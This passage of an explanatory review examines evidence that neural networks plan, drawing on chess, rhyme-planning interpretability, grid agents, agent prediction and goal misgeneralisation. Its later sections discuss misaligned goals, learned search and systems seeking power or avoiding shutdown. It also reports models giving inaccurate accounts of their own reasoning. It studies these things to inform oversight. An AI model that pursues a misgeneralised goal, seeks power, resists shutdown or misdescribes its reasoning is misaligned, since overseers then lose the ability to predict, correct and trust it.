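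This is good evidence that caution contributes to the wrong choices, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often the steering let the network play a solution it had already found by looking ahead. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Most forgotten puzzles have a sacrifice in their solution, so a push towards aggressive moves will sometimes produce the right answer by itself.

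BT4 shows a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that seemed unrelated to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the original low probability to features that gave too much weight to defence.

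Leela's training targets don't explain these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela learned a preference that works well in typical games and applied it to rare positions where it fails. Miłosz and colleagues found a related conflict in BT4, where extra training on puzzles alone raised its success on puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by about 258 rating points. Some of the caution may therefore be useful in full games.

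Leela partly meets the three conditions for planning. In many of the selected puzzles, it represents at least one later move of its own, and that information affects its first move, which is strong evidence of look-ahead. The piece-movement heads suggest that it also works out some consequences. Evidence that it compares lines is much weaker, and nobody has shown that it searches. The third condition, that plans influence what the system does, holds in some positions and fails in others. In the forgotten puzzles, an investigator who saw only Leela's moves might conclude that it hadn't looked ahead, and predictions of its move based only on its middle-layer activations would often be wrong.

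## Testing whether a language model plans ahead

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break. Each token takes one pass through the model's layers, much as Leela needs one pass for a position. Unlike in Leela, attention heads in later passes can use the activations from earlier tokens. A plan the model forms at the start of a sentence could therefore guide the rest of it, even if the plan never appears in the text.

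Rhyme provides a simple test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". We can't tell from the couplet alone whether the model improvised, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led to it.

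Scores on planning benchmarks, which ask a model to write out a plan and check whether it works, don't show whether the model plans ahead or follows fixed responses. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2023 to 2025 that found models weak at this task, and an argument that a system which takes the same time on every token can't reason in a principled way by itself. Those models are now out of date, but newer scores would have the same problem. A model can score well by recalling similar problems or by working out the plan in writing, and a model that plans a few words ahead may still fail at a long puzzle. Maar and colleagues point out that people are limited planners too, yet they plan the words of a sentence before they say them.

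### Candidate rhymes at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network with 30 million features to imitate much of Haiku's computation. A feature is a unit that stays inactive on most inputs and often corresponds to a single concept, such as a word or a sound. They traced which features contributed to "rabbit", then suppressed or strengthened those features in Haiku itself.

Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later helped to produce the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and for meaning combining at the last word.

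Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku write "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending. The tracing suggests that the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before comparisons, which made "like" more probable.

The researchers also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", making this change at one token at a time. It affected the last word only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line that ended in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the added feature overrode the rhyme, and Haiku fitted the rest of the line to the new word.

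This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a line's words to lead to a planned ending, but it is less clear how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their second network lacked the right features or because Haiku hadn't planned. Across all kinds of prompts, their tracing method gave them satisfying insight in about a quarter of cases.

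Anthropic later repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, with a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which uses one copy of a model trained to describe an activation in words and another trained to turn the description back into an activation. At the line break after "grab it", the tool's description of Opus's activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both descriptions back into activations and steered Opus with the difference between them. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

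The edit is better evidence than the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that such descriptions can be wrong, and the description for this couplet mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

### Forward and backward planning

These experiments test for two effects. In forward planning, the model represents a future word, or a property of it such as its sound, before writing it, and this representation determines what it writes there. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the future word. The "rabbit" features in Haiku had both effects.

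In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and influences the words it writes before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets only the first condition, because the model would have written "is" whichever city was the capital. Hanna and Ameisen also don't accept being able to predict a future word from the model's activations as sufficient evidence of planning, since a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable future outputs but doesn't need to plan them.

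Backward planning is a form of look-ahead, but it doesn't have to meet all three conditions for planning. A model could steer a line towards "rabbit" without predicting how the line would turn out or comparing it with another. Haiku had two candidates active at once, which suggests it considers alternatives, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that it evaluates the lines they would lead to.

### Criteria for a planned word

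Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any text, without assuming how far ahead a model plans. They look for a feature that meets two criteria:

1. **Future-token encoding.** If the feature's direction goes straight to the part of the model that scores output tokens, a token that the model will write later is among the highest-scoring.
2. **Precursor influence.** Subtracting a multiple of that direction at an earlier point changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the future token, and removes the future token from the text.

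A feature that meets both is evidence of planning. One that meets the first but affects the future token only just before it appears is evidence of improvisation. The researchers withhold a verdict if the future token was already in the prompt or if the change turns the output into nonsense. Their results for Gemma-2-2B include all three outcomes:

| Verdict | Task | Future token | What the test showed |
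|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sort pairs by their second value | "1", from the sorting key x[1] | Without the feature, the model closed a bracket instead of writing a comma, never wrote "1" and failed the task |
| Improvisation | Complete the carrot couplet | "habit", from "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" | The features for "habit" affected only the last word |
| Can't say | Keep the groups of numbers that k divides | "for" | The code broke down, and "for" was already in the prompt |

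Nainani and colleagues ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and reached neither verdict on the other 36. The base version, which lacks the extra training in following instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time. Planning tasks may be harder, but the base model's activations suggest a more specific problem. When asked for a formula for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, the base model had features for the "2" in the right answer and for a "−" that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the features for "−" made it write the right formula.

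The planning verdicts are somewhat uncertain. In the sorting task, the earliest feature for "1" was in the model's first layer, at the word "sorted". The first layer can do little to combine information from the rest of the prompt, so this feature may reflect a learned association between "sorted" and a common sorting key. Removing it could disrupt the code even if the model had never worked out which key it needed.

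The test can also miss planning. It detects particular tokens, so it would miss a case where the model had selected a rhyming sound but not yet a word. It would also miss a plan that supported the same next token as the immediate context did. The carrot couplet result is therefore evidence that Gemma-2-2B hadn't selected "habit" in advance, but the model could still have planned in some other way.

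### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues looked for sounds instead of words. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using ten groups of rhymes, such as words that end in "-ing" or "-ight". For each group, they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines. To steer from one rhyme to another, they subtracted the first rhyme's average from the second's and multiplied the result by 1.5. They added this to the activations of a single token in new couplets, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

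In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Except in the models weakest at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as those models normally rhyme. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

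To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the model had written the second line to reach a certain rhyme, the rest of that line should still lead to that rhyme without the first line. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate.

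A related experiment used questions with one-word answers. Steering at the question mark could change an answer such as "an eye" to "a heart", and the article changed along with the noun. Since the article comes first, the model must have had some information about the noun when it chose between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found this in all 23 models and concluded that internal planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion or more parameters.

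### Little backward planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and reached a more cautious conclusion. Their first task also required choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a".

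The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that promoted "an". Removing such features made the models worse at examples that called for "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the errors in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. There was little effect on examples that called for "a", which is the more common article and depends less on these features. Strengthening the "accountant" features had a much weaker effect when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planned noun seems to influence the article partly through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an", and not just through a direct association between the two words.

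Couplets require a plan that lasts longer. The largest model completed about 60% of them with a true rhyme. In the typical circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the model shows little sign of planning when it starts the second line. Features that mark the approaching end of the line later cause the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

To change the rhyme, the researchers reversed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the line changed too. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers gave each model both the original line and the new one, without the last word, and steered it towards the new rhyme in both cases. Each model produced the new rhyme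 about equally often after either line, so the new wording led up to that rhyme no better than the original wording did.

They did find signs of planning over a shorter distance. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features during simple stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word.

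### Information that a model may not use

*Where's the Plan?* tests whether a model's activations at the line break in a couplet can be used to predict the rhyme word, which appears about eight tokens later. It covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets, and these did far better than similar probes on ordinary text, which at that distance were no better than guessing from word frequencies. In each family, probes at the line break outperformed those at the first token of the new line most clearly in the largest model.

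Patching gave very different results. The researchers took activations from a prompt with another rhyme and put them into the model at one token, in all layers at once. Patching at the line break produced the other rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but no more than 7% of the time in any of the other 13 models. Patching at the last word of the first line produced it 75% to 85% of the time in the largest model of each family.

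In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but the models hardly used it there. The line break may hold the information only because it attends to the word before it. But in Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30. *Where's the Plan?* traces most of this shift to five attention heads. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, while patching random sets of heads had no effect.

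Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to repeat the Haiku experiment on two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and also found nothing at the line break. Jacopin suppressed the features for one rhyme and added those for another at every token of a prompt. In the main example, the probability of the added word rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at the last token. The prompt contained all of a poem's fourth line except its last word. An edit at this point shows that the features can determine the next word, which would also be true in a model that improvises.

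### Why the conclusions differ

The studies share a task but intervened in different places and measured different things:

| Study | Models | Place of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | New last word in 70% of 25 poems, with earlier words adapted to it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line, or line break | New rhyme in every model, but at the line break mainly in two |
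| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | New rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models, with little preparation for it |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line, or line break | At the line break, a new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B only |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Every token of the prompt | New word, from the last token only |

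Much of the disagreement comes from where the change is made. Editing the last word of the first line changes what the model has to rhyme with. A model that improvised, looking back at that word only when it needed a rhyme, would respond to the edit just as a model that planned would. Maar and colleagues count successful steering there as evidence of forward planning, but that result alone doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation.

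An effect at the line break is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model has already chosen a rhyming word. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B may copy the sound of the first line's last word to the line break, where the model later retrieves it to find a rhyme. The patching prompts also included the first few words of the second line, and the researchers scored only the ending, so their result concerns forward planning. The evidence for backward planning in the same model comes from Maar and colleagues, who found that steering at the line break also produced lines that led up to the new rhyme.

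The two tests of backward planning also measure different things. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so the words of the second line were the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer. Suppose the second line contains a faint hint that raises the chance of the right rhyme from 5% to 15% when there is no other clue. If the model can also look up the rhyme, it might succeed 40% of the time with or without the hint. The first test would then detect the hint and the second would miss it, and both results would be correct.

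A hint of this kind may come very late in the line. In another of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering towards "-ain" made Gemma2 9B end a line with "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". Once the model has written "sun and", "rain" is easy to predict even without the first line. The researchers found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually made a difference only near the end of the second. This fits with the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found.

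The papers' findings therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the open models seem to keep the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and use it late in the next, perhaps preparing a few words in advance. Haiku is the clearest case of a model that sometimes has particular words ready before the line begins and builds the line around them.

Training may explain why such planning is uncommon. In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts each word of an existing text and then receives the real word, regardless of its prediction. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model trained by reinforcement on its own output would benefit more from planning, because it has to continue from its mistakes. Maar and colleagues did find higher planning scores in instruction-tuned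 models than in their base versions. Results from small open models are therefore a poor guide to the strongest current models, which are larger and have had more training of this kind.

### A language-model agent on a grid

An agent's plan is about actions and their results, which are easier to check than the quality of a line of verse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one move at a time. The researchers counted a move as correct if it followed a shortest route to the goal. Every move was correct on grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% were correct in the densest mazes.

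To check for habits such as a preference for going right, the researchers rotated and mirrored the grids, exchanged rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which is evidence against a habit tied to one direction or layout. But a simple heuristic of moving toward the goal and around obstacles would also pass this test, and like the model, it would be perfect on open grids and poor in mazes.

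A second experiment added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

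The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its detours resemble the behavior of the overtrained rat that keeps pressing for spoiled food, since a planner would have predicted that the key opened nothing. But the model ignored the key in 83% of the runs without a door, so the association influenced its choices but did not fully determine them. The preference on the two-route grids is weaker evidence of a habit, because taking the route with the key added no steps.

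### Decoding the agent's map and plan

The researchers also trained probes on the activations just before the written reasoning began and just after it ended. A small neural network could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from these activations. It identified about 75% of the squares correctly before the reasoning and 60% after it. The predicted positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the real ones.

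This map might explain some of the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average would have been correct on the decoded map. Such mistakes, like those of the searching system with an outdated map, wouldn't be evidence against planning. But two of the four moves are often on a shortest route, so even random errors in the map would make many wrong moves look right.

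Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, compared with 66.5% using those from after. But for sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave more accurate predictions. The probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%, compared with about 0.1% and 0.006% for random guessing.

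Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though. Routes often repeat the same move several times, so a probe that used only the general direction of the goal would do much better than chance. The board-only probes that Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban would be a stronger comparison. To check whether their probe was solving the maze by itself, the researchers made it larger and found that its predictions didn't consistently improve.

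They also did not show that the decoded plan affects the moves. They patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Patching single layers at the tokens where the probes read the map and plan had no effect. For this agent, the evidence for an internal plan therefore shows only that the model contains information that look-ahead could use.

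### When the plan is in the text

After the agent reasoned, its activations contained more information about the next move and less about distant ones, possibly because the model had written down its route and could read the later steps from the text. Maar and colleagues call planning "implicit" when the plan is in the activations and "explicit" when it is in the output. A model that reasons in writing can do either or both, so failing to find a plan in its activations does not show that it has none.

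Writing also changes what a model can compute, because each token adds another pass that can build on the text so far. A model can list two routes, work out where each leads and choose one, using the text as memory. The argument that a fixed amount of time per token rules out reasoning does not apply to the model and its text together. If the text determines the choice, the two together can meet all three conditions for planning, even if no single pass does.

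A model's account of its reasoning may differ from the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. The example shows that a plausible description of a procedure is poor evidence that the model followed it. Because the explanation came after the answer, the example doesn't rule out that reasoning written before an answer affects it.

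Reasoning written before an answer can also follow a choice the model has already made. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote an argument for it. They interpret this as internal planning, with the answer as the future word and the argument as the words that lead up to it. On this interpretation, the model formed its plan before writing the steps.

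An investigator can separate these cases by editing the text and the activations in turn. Suppose a model stands at B3 on the small grid, with a wall on B4, and has written that it will go round by the top row. The bottom row is just as short, which allows four tests:

- **Change the route.** Replace "top" with "bottom" in the text and let the model continue. If it moves down, the text affects its move. If it still moves up, the choice probably depends on something else.
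- **Change a prediction.** Leave the stated choice out and add a false remark that the top row is blocked further on. If the model now chooses the bottom row, its written predictions affect which route it takes. This is a test of whether it evaluates its options, which changing the route alone doesn't show.
- **Remove the reasoning.** If the model makes the same move without writing anything, it didn't need the text for this choice, though it might on a harder grid.
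- **Change the activations first.** Before the model starts to write, patch in activations from a run on the same grid in which it chose the bottom row. If it now argues for the bottom row, it had at least partly made its choice before it gave any reasons.

The last test needs many runs, because a model that picks its words with some randomness may choose either route from the same starting point. The investigator should compare how often the model argues for each route with and without the patch. The investigator should also patch in activations from a run in which the model chose the top row, to check that the disturbance from patching doesn't change the choice by itself.

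## What the answer changes for prediction and control

Knowing whether a system reacts or plans helps an observer predict what it will do when conditions change. On the small grid, a wall on B4 will stop a system that follows the table of arrows. A system that searches with an up-to-date map will still reach B5, though the observer may not be able to predict whether it will take the top or the bottom row.

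### Forecasting the next five moves

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much it helps to see inside an agent. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each:

- **MuZero** searches with a learned world model before every move.
- **Thinker** also has a learned world model, but it learns for itself how to plan with it.
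- **DRC** is the network with repeated layers from the earlier Sokoban studies. Chung and colleagues call it an implicit planner.
- **IMPALA** is a model-free agent that they class as non-planning.

The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves, using up to 50,000 recorded steps per agent. A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. One version of the network received only the current board and the agent's current move. Another also received part of the agent's internal computation, which for MuZero was the line of play its search had visited most often.

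Seeing MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of five-move forecasts from 40% to 87%. If mistakes on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. Forecasts based on a visible plan can still be wrong, because MuZero searches again before each move and may choose a different plan. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the forecasts only moderately.

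This doesn't mean that planners are more predictable in general. MuZero's plan comes as a list of moves and predicted boards, while a DRC's plan is spread over its activations, and the forecaster had to learn to read it from the recorded steps. This DRC had also received only a tenth as much training as the one in which Bush and colleagues decoded a plan. IMPALA's activations helped too, so part of the gain may have come from activations being easier to learn from than a picture of the board, a possibility that Chung and colleagues mention but don't resolve. They also classed IMPALA as non-planning because of its design and the weak results of such agents on planning tasks, without examining its internals.

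The most accurate forecasts came from simulating the agent. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers trained a world model alongside the agent, ran the agent inside it for five steps and gave the forecaster the results. This worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. A frozen policy does the same thing in an accurate copy of the world as in the real one, whether it reacts or plans, so an investigator with a good simulator can predict a system's next moves without knowing how it chooses them.

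Good simulators aren't always available, so the researchers made the world models worse in three ways. They used a much smaller model, which could wrongly predict that a box would pass through a wall. They randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves, which their model couldn't anticipate. They also displayed the agent up to one square from its real position. Move forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they were based on a plan than when they were based on a simulation. In a faulty simulation, an agent meets boards unlike any in its training and may behave strangely. But an agent can still follow a plan made with a faulty model.

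In a second task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the blue square didn't affect the reward, so training didn't lead the networks to represent it. The same could happen with anything an overseer cares about that doesn't affect the reward, such as whether a delivery robot will cross a wet floor. MuZero's and Thinker's plans did help, because the researchers had trained those agents' world models to predict the whole board. When the models were poor, neither method was consistently better at this task.

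### What past behaviour leaves open

Observers often have neither a readable plan nor a good simulator, so they must rely on a system's past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how little this may reveal. They assume that the system always takes the action that is best according to its world model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of every action in the original environment. The world model is a mathematical description that fits the system's choices, so the proofs don't depend on how the system works inside.

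Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which an observer can't tell apart. Types 1 and 4 naturally have one level of blood pressure, and types 2, 3 and 5 have another. A helps types 3 and 4, while B helps types 1, 2 and 4. The hospital then admits patients who take a drug that gives everyone the blood pressure of types 1 and 4. The record doesn't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond at that level. In one world model that fits the record, B would help types 3 and 5, and A would help none of the three. In another, A would help all three and B none.

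| Share of patients helped | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, in one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, in the other model | 80% | 40% |

Both models explain everything the system has done so far, but they lead to opposite choices for the new patients.

An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. Let q be the share of past patients who already had the new blood pressure, and s the share of those patients whom a treatment helped. In the worst case, the treatment helps none of the other patients, and its success rate is qs. In the best case, it helps all of them, and the rate is qs + (1 − q). Suppose q is 0.4, and s is 0.5 for treatment A and 1 for treatment B. B's worst case is 0.4 and A's best case is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. If q were 0.9,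 these figures would be 0.9 and 0.55, and the observer could rule out A. Past behaviour is therefore a much better guide to conditions that were already common than to those that were rare.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that the prediction can fail completely. If the system learns that part of its environment has changed, and the observer knows nothing about how, then no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The same is true if the system may have its own goal with no known relation to the one the observer measures. Watching the system in several environments narrows the possibilities.

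These are worst cases, and some of the world models they allow may be far-fetched. But they show why it matters whether the medical system plans. A fixed policy that gives everyone treatment B, whatever other drugs they take, will keep doing so. A planner that has learned about the drug may switch, and the observer can't tell from its record whether it will. To predict a planner in new conditions, the observer needs to know more about its world model and goal.

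### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

The two kinds of system also fail differently. When conditions change, a fixed policy may repeat a response that no longer fits. This can cause an accident, but the policy won't work out a way past an unfamiliar obstacle. A planner with a good model can find new ways to reach whatever goal it has.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A system with a capability failure no longer does anything sensible in a new environment, while one with goal misgeneralisation still acts competently, but towards something other than what its training rewarded. The researchers produced goal misgeneralisation in networks that play simple video games.

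In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They also made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. This suggests it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

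Success rates can hide such a failure. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidental.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

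None of this requires planning, since a rule such as "run right and jump over obstacles" would explain the behaviour in CoinRun. The attempts to reach the pictures look more like a reaction to the appearance of keys than planning, because a planner with an adequate world model would have predicted that the attempts would fail. Langosco and colleagues used the agent-and-device score to define goal misgeneralisation, but they calculated it only for sample paths in a small grid world. They say their work doesn't address whether the networks had learned to optimise.

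### The network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always within five squares of the top-right corner in each direction. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner.

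The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Using three distances in each maze, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. A planner that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it would consider the number of steps. The mouse's choice of goal therefore seems to depend partly on how close the cheese is in a straight line.

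About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was in another place. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network to a high value. This didn't work for every destination, and moving the real cheese was more effective, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they didn't find.

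These experiments show that people can partly control where a network goes without knowing how it finds its way. They changed the network's representation of where the cheese is, whereas the Sokoban interventions rewrote a plan. The maze network may look ahead too. Its mazes have only one route between any two squares, and the mouse often takes the right branch in mazes it has never seen, so the network probably computes something about where each branch leads. The study didn't test whether the network represents the route.

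### Learned search with an unintended goal

The main worry about systems that do search comes from an argument that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization*:

1. Training adjusts a network until it earns a high reward. The result may be a network that itself searches through options and picks the one that scores best by some internal criterion.
2. Training doesn't set this criterion directly. It rewards only the behaviour that results, so any criterion that leads to good actions during training can survive.
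3. In a new environment, the criterion and the reward may favour different actions. The system will then search competently for ways to satisfy the wrong criterion.

Suppose the goal was always at B5 during training on the small grid. A system that searches for a route to B5 and one that searches for a route to the marked goal would have made the same moves. Now move the goal to A1 and start each system at B2:

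| System | Goal at A1 | Goal at A1 and a wall on B4 |
|---|---|---|
| Table of arrows | Walks to B5 | Gets stuck at B3 |
| Search for a route to B5 | Walks to B5 | Goes round the wall to B5 |
| Search for a route to the marked goal | Walks to A1 | Walks to A1 |

Moving the goal shows which systems have learned the wrong target. Adding a wall as well helps separate the lookup table from the system that searches for a route to B5. The searching system is harder to stop because it can find a way around the wall. As before, a rule for stepping around obstacles would also get past the wall, so this result alone doesn't show that a system is searching.

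Langosco and colleagues compare the argument to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also point out that learned search and goal misgeneralisation can occur separately. A network can learn the wrong goal without searching, and one that searches can pursue the right goal by unacceptable means.

If the Sokoban network's route-building counts as search, the network is some evidence for the first two steps, because its internal preferences differ slightly from its reward. But the difference leads to only a few extra moves, and this doesn't show that a large system would end up with a seriously harmful goal.

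Power, such as money, computer access or the ability to avoid shutdown, is useful for many goals, so a system that works out how to reach its goal may find that gaining power is a good intermediate step. Some researchers find this argument most convincing for systems that plan. A planner could discover such a step even if its training had never rewarded it, while a reactive system would probably need to have been rewarded for it in similar situations. For the same reason, a planner with a better world model might seek power even if earlier versions never did. A planner whose decisions improve with computing time could also become more capable after safety testing just because its operators give it longer to think.

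### Habits that do harm

A system can be dangerous without planning. If acquiring resources was often rewarded during training, a network may learn to acquire them whenever it can, as the agent in the game with chests did with keys. Amortised planning carries a similar risk, because a network that learned from a planner's answers could take the planner's harmful steps in familiar situations without working out what they achieve.

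Habits can also be harder to correct. If operators make a harmful action useless for a system's goal, a planner that knows this has a reason to stop, at least while that remains true. A system with a fixed policy may keep taking the action until further training changes the policy, like the rat that keeps pressing the lever for spoiled food.

Most systems probably combine planning with habit. Gemma-2-2B planned some of the words in its programs and improvised others, and in Leela a learned preference for safe moves sometimes overrides a solution found by look-ahead. An agent might choose its general approach by habit and plan the details, or plan the approach and carry it out through routines. Overseers would then need to check for both kinds of failure, on the tasks where each is likely.

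### Choosing tests and safeguards

**Coverage testing**, which means trying the system in as many as possible of the situations it will meet, works best for a fixed policy. If the system passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure, an investigator can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such situations, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. This result is weak evidence about situations of a different kind, which a planner may create by finding a new way to reach its goal.

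Training on a wider range of situations also helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. In a replication by Shah and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level. Varied training can also help a planner, because fewer wrong goals fit a wider range of tasks.

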